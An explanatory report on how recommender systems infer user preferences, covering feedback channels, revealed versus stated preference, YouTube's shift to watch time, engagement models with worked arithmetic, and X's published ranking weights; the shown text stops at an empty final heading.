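# User controls and feedback signals in recommender systems

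## How people tell a recommender what they want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user of a service. Social networks, streaming services, news sites and online shops use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. Its information about what a person wants comes instead from what they do in ordinary use, their answers to questions the service asks, and the settings they change.

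### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes, in simplified form, the basic design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough algorithm picks candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, from a pool that may contain billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. A last step compares the top items with one another, for instance to stop a single topic from filling the screen.

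According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, a lightweight model selects about 700 posts from accounts a person follows, and the system then scores and ranks about 500 of them. The scores are based on predictions of how long the person will spend on a post, whether they will skip it, whether they will send it to someone in a direct message, and whether they will turn on the sound of a video.

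The system has to turn these predictions into one number, the ranking score. Usually it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P₁(u, i) + w₂ · P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i the item. P₁ is the probability, as a model estimates it, that this user will take action 1 (say, a click) on this item, and w₁ is the weight that the company gives to that action. Many systems add terms that have nothing to do with the user's reactions, such as a rating of the source's credibility. The code that X has published for its main feed also ends in a weighted combination of this kind. Weights can be negative too. In an engineering post about Explore, the part of Instagram that shows posts from unfamiliar accounts, Meta (2023) described a score with one such term. In the notation used here it comes to:

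score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) − w₃ · P(see less) + …

Suppose the weights are 1 for a click, 2 for a like and 10 for "see less", and that two posts compete for the top place. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.30 |

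Post B ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to click on it. If the company cuts the weight of "see less" from 10 to 1, post A scores 0.38 and post B scores 0.345, so post A ranks higher. The predictions about the user are the same in both cases. The company has changed its view of how much a rejection should count against a click, which a model can't learn from the data. According to Meta, engineers tune the weights to improve the metrics they have chosen without hurting others.

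Ranking by the probability of such reactions is informally called optimising for engagement. Below, engagement means the behavioural signals and likes that platforms count and usually rank by. Stray and colleagues add in their own definition that people *think* these behaviours correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This correlation is assumed, and it may hold for some kinds of content but not others.

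A user's actions and requests can affect a recommender at several points. Unfollowing an account removes its posts from the candidate pool, and the models use past clicks to make predictions. Models can also predict how a user would answer a question. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, one model estimates how likely a user would be to choose "Interested" if the app offered the choice.

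### Signals, feedback and controls

Stray and colleagues place the ways users communicate with a recommender on a spectrum from implicit to explicit. Clicks, shares and dwell time, which is how long a user stays on an item, are at the implicit end. They use "feedback" for signals between the two ends, where the user is still fairly passive and the system prompts them for a preference with a survey question or like and dislike buttons. Controls, which let the user deliberately change a setting, are at the explicit end.

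The categories on this spectrum overlap, and sources classify the like button differently. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reported on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, many of them from large platforms. They class a like as engagement, along with clicks and watch time, because other users can see it and because only controls directly change what a feed shows. Stray and colleagues count it as feedback. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists "Like" among the ways users can customise what they see. Each classification is reasonable, since people can use a like to acknowledge a friend, rate a post or instruct the ranking system, and their intention can't be determined from the tap alone.

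Researchers have traditionally called ratings and likes "explicit feedback" and everything people do in passing "implicit feedback". *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) still classes a thumbs-up as explicit feedback and scrolling quickly past a post as implicit feedback. But a written request to see no more football is much more explicit than a thumbs-up, and the traditional terms have no separate word for it. In this report, a *behavioural signal* is something a user does in ordinary use from which the system infers a preference. *Elicited feedback* is a response that the system invites to what it has shown, such as a like, a star rating or a survey answer. A *control* is a feature that lets the user deliberately change what the system will show.

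Cunningham and colleagues note that "see more" and "see less" have served both as survey answers and as buttons. A survey usually goes to a random sample of users and posts, while a button is always available and its responses come from self-selected users.

### Questions to ask of each channel

Seven questions bring out how one channel differs from another:

- Who starts the exchange, the user or the service?
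- How much effort does it take?
- How much data does it yield?
- Does it concern one item or the whole feed?
- Can the user foresee the effect?
- How long does the effect last?
- Must the system obey, or may other considerations outweigh what the user said?

Behavioural signals take no effort from the user, and platforms collect many orders of magnitude more of them than of survey answers. Asking users for more effort yields richer information, but from fewer people. *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, by Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing ways to express a preference. Participation is lowest for controls other than follow buttons. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch them.

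A study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, shows how steep the trade-off can be and why a service might accept it anyway. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. For the 551 guesses that members followed with an actual rating at least a day later, the correlation between guess and rating was 0.69. The correlation was 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the guesses to all the information available to the recommenders cut the prediction error by 26%.

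So people know things about their own taste that their record lacks. For example, they may have loved the director's earlier work without ever rating it. But the result has limits. The 551 guesses came from 277 people who answered a prompt nearly everyone ignored and then chose to watch and rate the film. Also, when the task was to put one member's films in order, which is closer to what a recommender does, the guesses were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this sample.

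A recommender has to infer more from feedback on one item than from a setting for the whole feed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony, which could mean that they like the awards, the singer or the dress. A setting for the whole feed removes that ambiguity but requires users to know what to ask for, which is often too much to expect. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that research on user control has generally assumed that people know which adjustment to make, while some know only that something about their feed feels off.

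The effect of an instruction to a recommender can be hard to foresee. "Don't show me any sports" is fairly clear, but "show me more videos like this one" is much less so, because videos can be alike in many ways. Even "show less about football" leaves open whether a player's political protest counts, how much to cut, and whether the change is permanent or only for this session. Users' satisfaction with a control and their impressions of its effect are also weak evidence that it works. Stray and colleagues, who give the examples above, cite two relevant experiments. In one, people were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, even though the controls had random effects. In the other, people could set how diverse their feed was, but the diversity they perceived was unrelated to the diversity they got.

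Some controls bind the recommender and others only influence it, a difference that is easy to miss in the wording of help pages. Meta promises that Instagram users who hide a post "won't see that post again" in their feed, but says that hiding it only "helps to limit" similar content. On Explore, pressing "Not Interested" means that the system "will attempt to filter out" such posts. A binding control works outside the formula's sum, by removing the item from the pool or replacing the ranking with a different order, such as newest first. A non-binding control becomes one more input to the sum. If a user's complaints raised the predicted chance of "see less" for a post from 0.005 to 0.02, the post would lose 0.15 points at the weight of 10 used above, and a strong enough prediction of clicks and likes would offset that loss.

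### Revealed and stated preference

The choice of channel raises an old dispute about what counts as good evidence of what people want. A *revealed preference* is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and a *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford uses his own taste in music as an example. The music he professes to like is his stated preference, and the record of what he actually plays is his revealed preference. Economists have long held revealed preferences in higher regard. People say they would pay for healthier food but order the cheap burger, and they say they want independent bookshops but buy their books online.

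Recommender designers understandably adopted revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. A platform can observe a choice every few seconds without interrupting anyone. Edelman (2021) criticizes revealed preference in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, but grants that it is simple, robust, fine-grained and applicable to everything, and that any rival source of information would have to match it in these respects.

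People sometimes choose things for reasons other than wanting them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips and would like more, or is hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

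One model treats each user as two decision-makers, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective one gets value from each item on the platform until, at some random point, it has had enough. The impulsive one responds only to the item on the screen. With probability p it finds the item appealing, and the user moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. If users were only reflective, a longer session would mean a happier user, as the revealed-preference view assumes. But the impulsive side keeps them scrolling after they have had enough, for an average of p/(1 − p) more items per session, which is one item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether a change to the feed gave people more of what they value or only raised p.

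Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare, and find that it can still fail them. Commercial motives may make the problem worse, but the argument does not depend on them. The argument also does not condemn everything with instant appeal, since people may be glad, on reflection, to get more of something they keep returning to. It does assume that people's reflective preferences represent what they really want. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt this premise as a point of view, and someone who sees nothing wrong with spending an evening on silly videos could reject it.

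Impulse is only one reason why people's behaviour can misrepresent what they want. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many people deplore the angry tone of online debate but still engage with outrage. They may be acting on impulse, but they may also underestimate how much it harms them over time or lack better alternatives. Engagement data don't distinguish these cases from enthusiasm. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that prediction adds to the distortion because fast reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements. This makes them easier to predict, so a system that predicts behaviour well will favour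 them. Lerman offers this as a framework and does not test it, but it would explain why better prediction need not make people happier with their feeds.

There is some direct evidence of a gap between what people say they want and what they engage with. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked Americans aged 18 to 24 what news they wanted and compared the answers with how they engaged with a mock feed. Participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from sources rated unreliable by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The 20 follow-up interviews cannot establish how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out people without one. However, only four of the 48 people who began the survey were excluded for that reason.

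Users' answers to direct questions about what they want can also be distorted. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often seen clearly different results when they asked users whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. Asking whether users liked a post and whether it was good for the world also gave different results. The workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. People also tend to give answers that others would approve of, such as saying they want accurate news, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Kim and colleagues tried to get around this by having their own participants put together a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves.

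People sometimes don't yet know what they want from a recommender. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) use the term "reflective preferences" for wishes that people cannot state on demand, because these wishes form only as people weigh their goals against how the feed affects their time. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts users to reflect on this as they scroll, and tested it with 15 people over ten days. Participants who got the prompts refined their stated preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative themselves. Part of this difference is expected, since the prompts invited such refinements. Still, it suggests that leaving the settings alone does not mean a user approves of the feed.

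Neither kind of evidence is the same as a person's values, meaning what they consider important in life. Lerman wants researchers to treat behaviour, preference and value as three separate quantities, the last of which may itself change with what the algorithm shows. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further in *Like It or Not*, arguing that the field justifies itself by claiming to satisfy people's preferences but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. If they are right, more data of either kind will not solve the problem, because someone must first decide which preferences should count.

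Engineers work with proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about but can diverge from it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, when test scores decide which pupils move up, teachers start teaching to the test, and the scores no longer measure learning as well as they did.

Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely the user was to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content, as Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?*. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook then added dwell time, which depends on more than the headline. But dwell time is also a proxy for what users want, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

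## Watch time on YouTube

In 2012, YouTube shifted its ranking of videos from clicks to watch time, first for suggested videos in March and then for search results in October. Tubefilter (2012) reported that search rankings had previously depended mainly on a video's hits and likes. Uploaders could therefore gain by using thumbnails that promised something the video did not contain. In an August 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them.

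Besides checking whether people watched the videos they clicked on, YouTube now wanted its suggestions to lengthen the whole visit, including the next video and the ones after it. It warned uploaders that shortening their videos so that more viewers reached the end would not help. In the post, YouTube also said that the average household watched several hours of television a day, and that more viewing meant more revenue for its partners. It took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, but offered no separate measure of their happiness.

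YouTube reported that people clicked less and that total viewing time rose at once. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time fell along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube later claimed that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, so any early dip did not last. A decline in clickbait would lengthen the average view, but so would a ranking that favoured longer videos. Critics inside and outside the company told Fortune (2019) that the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

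### Viewing time as confidence

To use watch time in a ranking, engineers must decide how to infer preferences from it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky described an influential method for television in their 2008 paper, *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They had four weeks of viewing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, but no ratings. For each user u and programme i, they calculated r(u, i), the number of times the user had watched the programme. Watching 70% of it gave 0.7, watching it twice gave 2, and never watching it gave 0.

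It is tempting to treat r as the strength of the user's liking. Hu and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because someone's favourite film may be one they watch once, while they watch a series they only quite like every week. They took r as a sign of how sure the system could be that the user liked the programme at all, and split it into two quantities:

preference(u, i) = 1 if r(u, i) > 0, and 0 otherwise

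confidence(u, i) = 1 + α · r(u, i)

They found that α = 40 worked well. With that value, a programme the user has never watched has a preference of 0 and a confidence of 1. The confidence is low because the user may never have heard of the programme. A programme watched to 70% has a preference of 1 and a confidence of 29, and one watched twice has the same preference and a confidence of 81.

The model then gives each user a list of numbers, x(u), and each programme a list of the same length, y(i). To predict a preference, it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, written x(u) · y(i). Training looks for the lists that minimise

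Σ confidence(u, i) · (preference(u, i) − x(u) · y(i))² + λ · (Σ ‖x(u)‖² + Σ ‖y(i)‖²)

The first sum runs over every pair of user and programme, including pairs with no viewing. An error about a programme that someone watched twice is weighted 81 times as heavily as an equal error about one they never watched. The second part penalises large numbers in the lists, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

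Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week, leaving out programmes that a user had already watched. They measured the average position, in each user's ranked list, of the programmes that the user went on to watch. A random order would put them 50% of the way down, and ranking by popularity put them at 16.5%. With lists of 100 numbers, a version of the model that treated r itself as the preference reached 13.4%, a version with the yes-or-no preference but no confidence reached 10.5%, and the full model reached 8.6%. The amount of viewing therefore helped more as a measure of certainty than as a measure of liking. The test shows only that the model could predict what people would watch. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender is supposed to lead people to things they would otherwise have missed, and that testing this would take surveys and close study of users.

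### Weighting clicks by minutes

YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system that ranked candidate videos by expected watch time. They chose watch time because, they wrote, ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish (quoted in The Morning Paper's 2016 summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*).

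YouTube trained the ranking model on impressions, occasions when it showed someone a video. An impression was a positive example if the person clicked and a negative one if they did not. The engineers used logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Normally every example counts equally, but YouTube weighted each positive example by the time the person then spent watching and gave each negative example a weight of 1.

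With these weights, the odds that the model learns come close to the expected watch time. To see why, take N impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must give them all the same estimate m. Suppose that k of them led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ that add up to T. Training chooses the m that minimises

−T · log m − (N − k) · log(1 − m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives T/m = (N − k)/(1 − m), and rearranging gives the odds:

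m/(1 − m) = T/(N − k)

Now divide the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N. The top becomes T/N, the average watch time per impression, with zero minutes for each video that nobody clicked. The bottom becomes 1 − P, where P = k/N is the click rate:

odds = (average watch time per impression)/(1 − P)

When P is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are close to the average watch time per impression. Suppose that 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks and each viewer watches for five minutes. The average is 100/1,000 = 0.1 minutes per impression, and the odds are 100/980 = 0.102. If 500 impressions lead to clicks, the average is 2.5 minutes but the odds are 2,500/500 = 5, twice the average. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* found the same pattern in simulated data, where the two numbers agreed almost exactly when one impression in a thousand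 led to a click and differed by a factor of two when half of them did.

The method does address the problem YouTube set out to solve. If 4% of the people who see a misleading thumbnail click on it and leave after half a minute, the video's expected watch time is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 minutes. If 1.5% click on a plainer video and watch for six minutes, its expected watch time is 0.09 minutes. The misleading video would rank first by clicks but falls well behind when videos are ranked by expected watch time.

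### Watch time in 2025 and 2026

In an interview that YouTube published on September 1, 2026, Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said that the goal is long-term value for the user and that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". According to PPC Land's report on the interview, he said that the weight of each signal varies between people, devices and moments. For instance, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike more on a phone. He also said that YouTube does not want to assume that all time is valuable, since a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. YouTube surveys viewers to estimate how much of their viewing time they consider well spent.

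Beaupré gave no figures for the signals' weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much watch time still counts in the ranking. Outside the ranking, YouTube has let uploaders test several titles for one video since December 2025, and it picks the winner by watch time per impression, the same quantity that the 2016 model estimated. Other developers still openly pursue watch time. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) proposes a new way to predict it, on the grounds that longer viewing creates more chances to show advertisements.

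### What the minutes leave out

A video's length limits how long anyone can watch it. If 1% of the people who see a 20-minute lecture click on it, and all of them stop halfway, the lecture averages 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 minutes of watch time per impression. A two-minute repair guide that 4% click on and watch to the end averages only 0.08 minutes. Ranking by the share of the video that people watch would reverse this order, but it would favour very short videos, which are easy to finish. Researchers have developed several corrections for length, but each still relies on an assumption about how much extra watch time to allow for a longer video.

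An item's position also affects how much time people spend on it. A post far down the feed may get no time because nobody scrolled that far. People can also overlook items that are on screen. Beaupré described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's new videos, even though YouTube's logs showed that it had recommended them to this person 19 times. A system would have been wrong to count each of those impressions as a rejection.

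Another problem with dwell time on text is that people read at different speeds. A slow reader will spend longer on a post than a fast one, whatever either thinks of it. Comparing each person's dwell time with their own average removes much of this difference, but it can't show whether someone lingered on a post because it was good or because it was badly written.

Recorded watch time may include time when nobody was watching. Hu and colleagues noticed that many televisions stayed on one channel for hours, perhaps because the viewer was asleep or busy with something else. They assumed that only the first programme after a change of channel reflected a real choice, so they gave later ones less weight, with the third counting half and the fifth hardly at all. Their predictions were also no better for households that watched a lot of television than for most others. They suggested that this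 was because several people with different tastes were sharing one television. Autoplay creates the same uncertainty online about whether anyone is watching, because it starts the next video unless the viewer stops it.

### Hesitation and tolerance

People can give a recommendation their full attention without wanting it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in April 2026) examines people who spend time on recommendations they turn out not to want. It uses "hesitation" for being unsure whether an item is interesting, and "tolerance" for carrying on anyway, gaining nothing from the item and ending up uninterested.

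Two surveys run through CSDN, a Chinese online community for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Of the respondents, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation at some point. After spending a long time on something and then realising they were not interested, 59% felt frustrated or felt that they had wasted their time, and 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. The 70% figure may overstate how many would leave, because saying so in answer to a hypothetical question is much easier than doing it.

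Zou and colleagues therefore analysed behaviour records from Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. On Taobao they counted a click as tolerance if the user did not go on to save the product, put it in the cart or buy it. On Kuaishou they counted a view as tolerance if the person watched a smaller share of the video than their own average. On both platforms, people with more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. This does not show that tolerance caused the drop in activity, because people who are already losing interest in an app may both watch less of each video and open the app less often. The Taobao comparison has another weakness. It uses clicks to measure both activity and tolerance, so a user with an unusually busy week will score high on both and will probably click less the week after anyway.

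The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had treated every click as a positive example. Zou and colleagues counted a click as fully positive only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Two tests treated the remaining clicks as negative examples, while the other two kept them positive but gave them less weight the further the share watched fell below the person's average. Each test ran for seven days on 80,000 users, with a control group of similar size.

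| Test | Treatment of below-average views | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negative | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weakly positive | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weakly positive | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Next-day retention, the share of one day's users who come back the day after, improved on 21 of the 28 days. The daily changes ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Still, in three of the four tests, people spent less time on the service and were slightly more likely to return, so a company that judged the change by watch time alone would have rejected it.

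This measure of tolerance can only identify people who stop early. Someone who watches a whole video hoping for a payoff and regrets it still counts as a clear positive, as does someone who cannot stop watching.

### When longer sessions serve the user

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self can keep a user scrolling after the reflective self has had enough, shows when compulsion of this kind makes time misleading. It has four parameters:

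- p, as before, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user could have gained in the same time by doing something else.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. The p/(1 − p) items that the impulsive self adds are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. This gives two formulas:

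items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

In the table below, W is 1 and a platform makes one of two changes to its feed. (The values are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Feed | p | q | v | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
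| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Both changes double session length, but the first triples the value to the user and the second reduces it to zero. An experiment that compared session lengths would show the same result for both.

The last row also shows how a platform could lose a user without warning. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the visit would do more harm than good. At p = 0.8 the user is exactly indifferent. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user quits, and the average session drops from six items to none. Until then, engagement would have risen steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

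Greater instant appeal can also come with greater value. Suppose that q is 0.5 and v = 3 + 2p. With no impulsive appeal (p = 0), a session has two items and a net value of 4. At p = 0.5, it has three items and a net value of 5, so the user is better off and the platform is right to treat the longer session as a good sign. But 0.5 is the best value of p for the user. If the platform continues to maximise session length, it will push p to about 0.88, where sessions last nine or ten items and the net value falls to zero.

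Sessions can also grow longer and leave the user worse off when impulse plays no part. Someone who wants to repair a tap may spend longer on a series of videos than on one good one, because the series takes longer to show them how. With p = 0 and W = 1, a feed with q = 0.5 and v = 4 gives two items and a net value of 6, while a feed with q = 0.8 and v = 2 gives five items and a net value of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, within their model, the feed that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best one available only if its items are more moreish, or if they hold the user's interest for longer but are each worth less.

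Maximising engagement is safe if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A library of lectures might come close to this, but a general video site with everything from lectures to celebrity gossip probably does not. A company could look for signs of moreishness in how users respond to its design choices. If autoplay lengthens gossip sessions much more than science sessions, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

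### Judging a feed by whether people return

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If so, visits are better evidence of value than session length. A company could track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions and fewer visitors would suggest that the feed had become harder to leave but less worth opening.

Other researchers have built recommenders on this idea. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models how often a user interacts with the service. The rate rises when the value of recent recommendations exceeds a threshold and falls when it does not. In the model, long use also depletes the user's interest, so a break can increase use in the long run. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier, Lazaric and Nickel, tries to separate value from impulse by the timing of visits. It assumes that content which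 merely gratified a user may bring them back soon, but that this effect fades quickly, whereas content of real value makes them more likely to return for a long time. YouTube's stated goal in 2026 is similar, since Beaupré said that the company judges long-term value partly by whether people come back.

Return visits are a much sparser signal than watch time. A user may watch fifty videos in an evening and come back the next day, and credit for that one return has to be divided among all fifty. Outside events, such as a holiday or a new competitor, also affect whether users return. A good recommendation can also make another visit unnecessary, as when a video helps someone fix a tap.

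The more serious weakness is the assumption that opening an app is a considered choice. As Zou and colleagues point out, people also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative. Someone who reaches for their phone at every idle moment may open an app twenty times a day and regret most of the visits. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model and suggest it as a topic for future work. *System-2 Recommenders* proposes separating quick from lasting effects, which helps with impulses that fade, but a habit can last for years. Next-day retention, which Zou and colleagues measured in their experiment, is especially vulnerable to this problem because one day is too short to tell a satisfied user from one with a strong habit.

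## Replies, likes and reposts on X

On YouTube, most behavioural signals come from watching, and other users don't see them. On X (formerly Twitter), users also like posts, repost them to their own followers and write replies. Each of these actions takes at least a quick decision, so they might be better evidence of what people want than watch time. Replies are harder to interpret because people reply to strangers who infuriate them as well as to friends. A recommender that treats all replies alike may respond to an angry one by showing the user more posts that anger them.

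### What X has published

X's main feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. The company published code for it in January, May and August 2026. According to the description published with the May version (X, 2026), the posts are scored by a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from the AI company xAI. The network uses the user's recent likes, replies and other actions to estimate how likely they are to take each of 15 actions on each candidate post. Most of these are neutral or favourable, such as liking, replying, reposting, sharing and following the author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The ranking score is the usual weighted sum of these estimates, with negative weights for the four negative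 actions.

X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system, and that the transformer now determines what is relevant to a user from their history. The company still chooses the weights, but it left them out of the January release, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The May release added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* notes that it still lacked the exact weights and the full model. Outsiders knew that a reply counted for more than a like, but not how much more. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and said such releases give only a pretence of transparency.

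On August 13, 2026, X published the weights too. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as saying that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much X was releasing. The table compares some of these weights with those that Twitter published in April 2023 for an older ranking model. The 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere, a marketing-software company that copied them from Twitter's documentation. The 2026 figures come from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

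| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback other than a report | −74 | −31.2 (block), −43.2 (not interested), −58.8 (mute) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that the weights multiply one user's predicted probability of taking an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect a score without a very large weight. The negative weights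 also don't rank actions by how much displeasure they express, since a block, the harshest response to an author, counts for less than "not interested".

Outsiders also can't tell from the published code and weights whether X runs the same version on its own servers. Elon Musk, who controls X, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Nor can outsiders tell what data X trained the model on. In a commentary on the 2023 release, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argues that data matters much more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same records of user behaviour will generally act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records.

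### How an angry reply can outrank a like

In this example, two posts compete for a place in the feed of a user with firm political views. Post A is from a charity the user follows and supports, and Post B is from a politician the user can't stand. The weights below are from August 2026, but the probabilities are invented. The example includes only likes, replies and "not interested".

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score |
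|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.050 + 0.025 − 0.009 = 0.066 |
| Post B, before the user has replied to posts like it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 + 0.050 − 0.086 = −0.031 |
| Post B, after several angry replies | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.005 + 0.200 − 0.086 = 0.119 |

At first, post B's negative score puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Then the user sees a few similar posts and replies to argue with them. These replies enter the user's history, and the model raises its estimate of how likely the user is to reply to the next such post. Once this estimate passes about 3%, post B overtakes post A. At 4%, post B scores nearly twice as high, although the user is still ten times as likely to like post A. According to JOPR, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75. This would lower post B's score to 0.089, which is still higher than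 post A's. With the 2023 weights, post A would score 0.103 and post B 0.397 after the angry replies.

This can become a feedback loop, because a higher place in the feed gives the user more chances to reply, and each reply raises the estimate again. The prediction is accurate, since the user probably will reply. The mistake is treating a likely reply as a reason to show the post. X's May description lists only one prediction for replies, which does not distinguish angry replies from friendly ones.

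The negative weights can reverse this ranking. If the predicted chance of "not interested" for post B rose from 0.2% to just over 0.3%, the post would drop below post A again. But the user has to press the button instead of arguing. *Don't Feed It*, a personal essay about the urge to answer provocative posts, suggests why people often don't. Muting and blocking are invisible to others, and scrolling past can feel like conceding the point, while replying at least feels like doing something. The urge is strongest when a post concerns the reader's own rights and most of the existing replies agree with it. People may therefore find it hardest not to reply to the posts that upset them most.

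### Asking users about their own feeds

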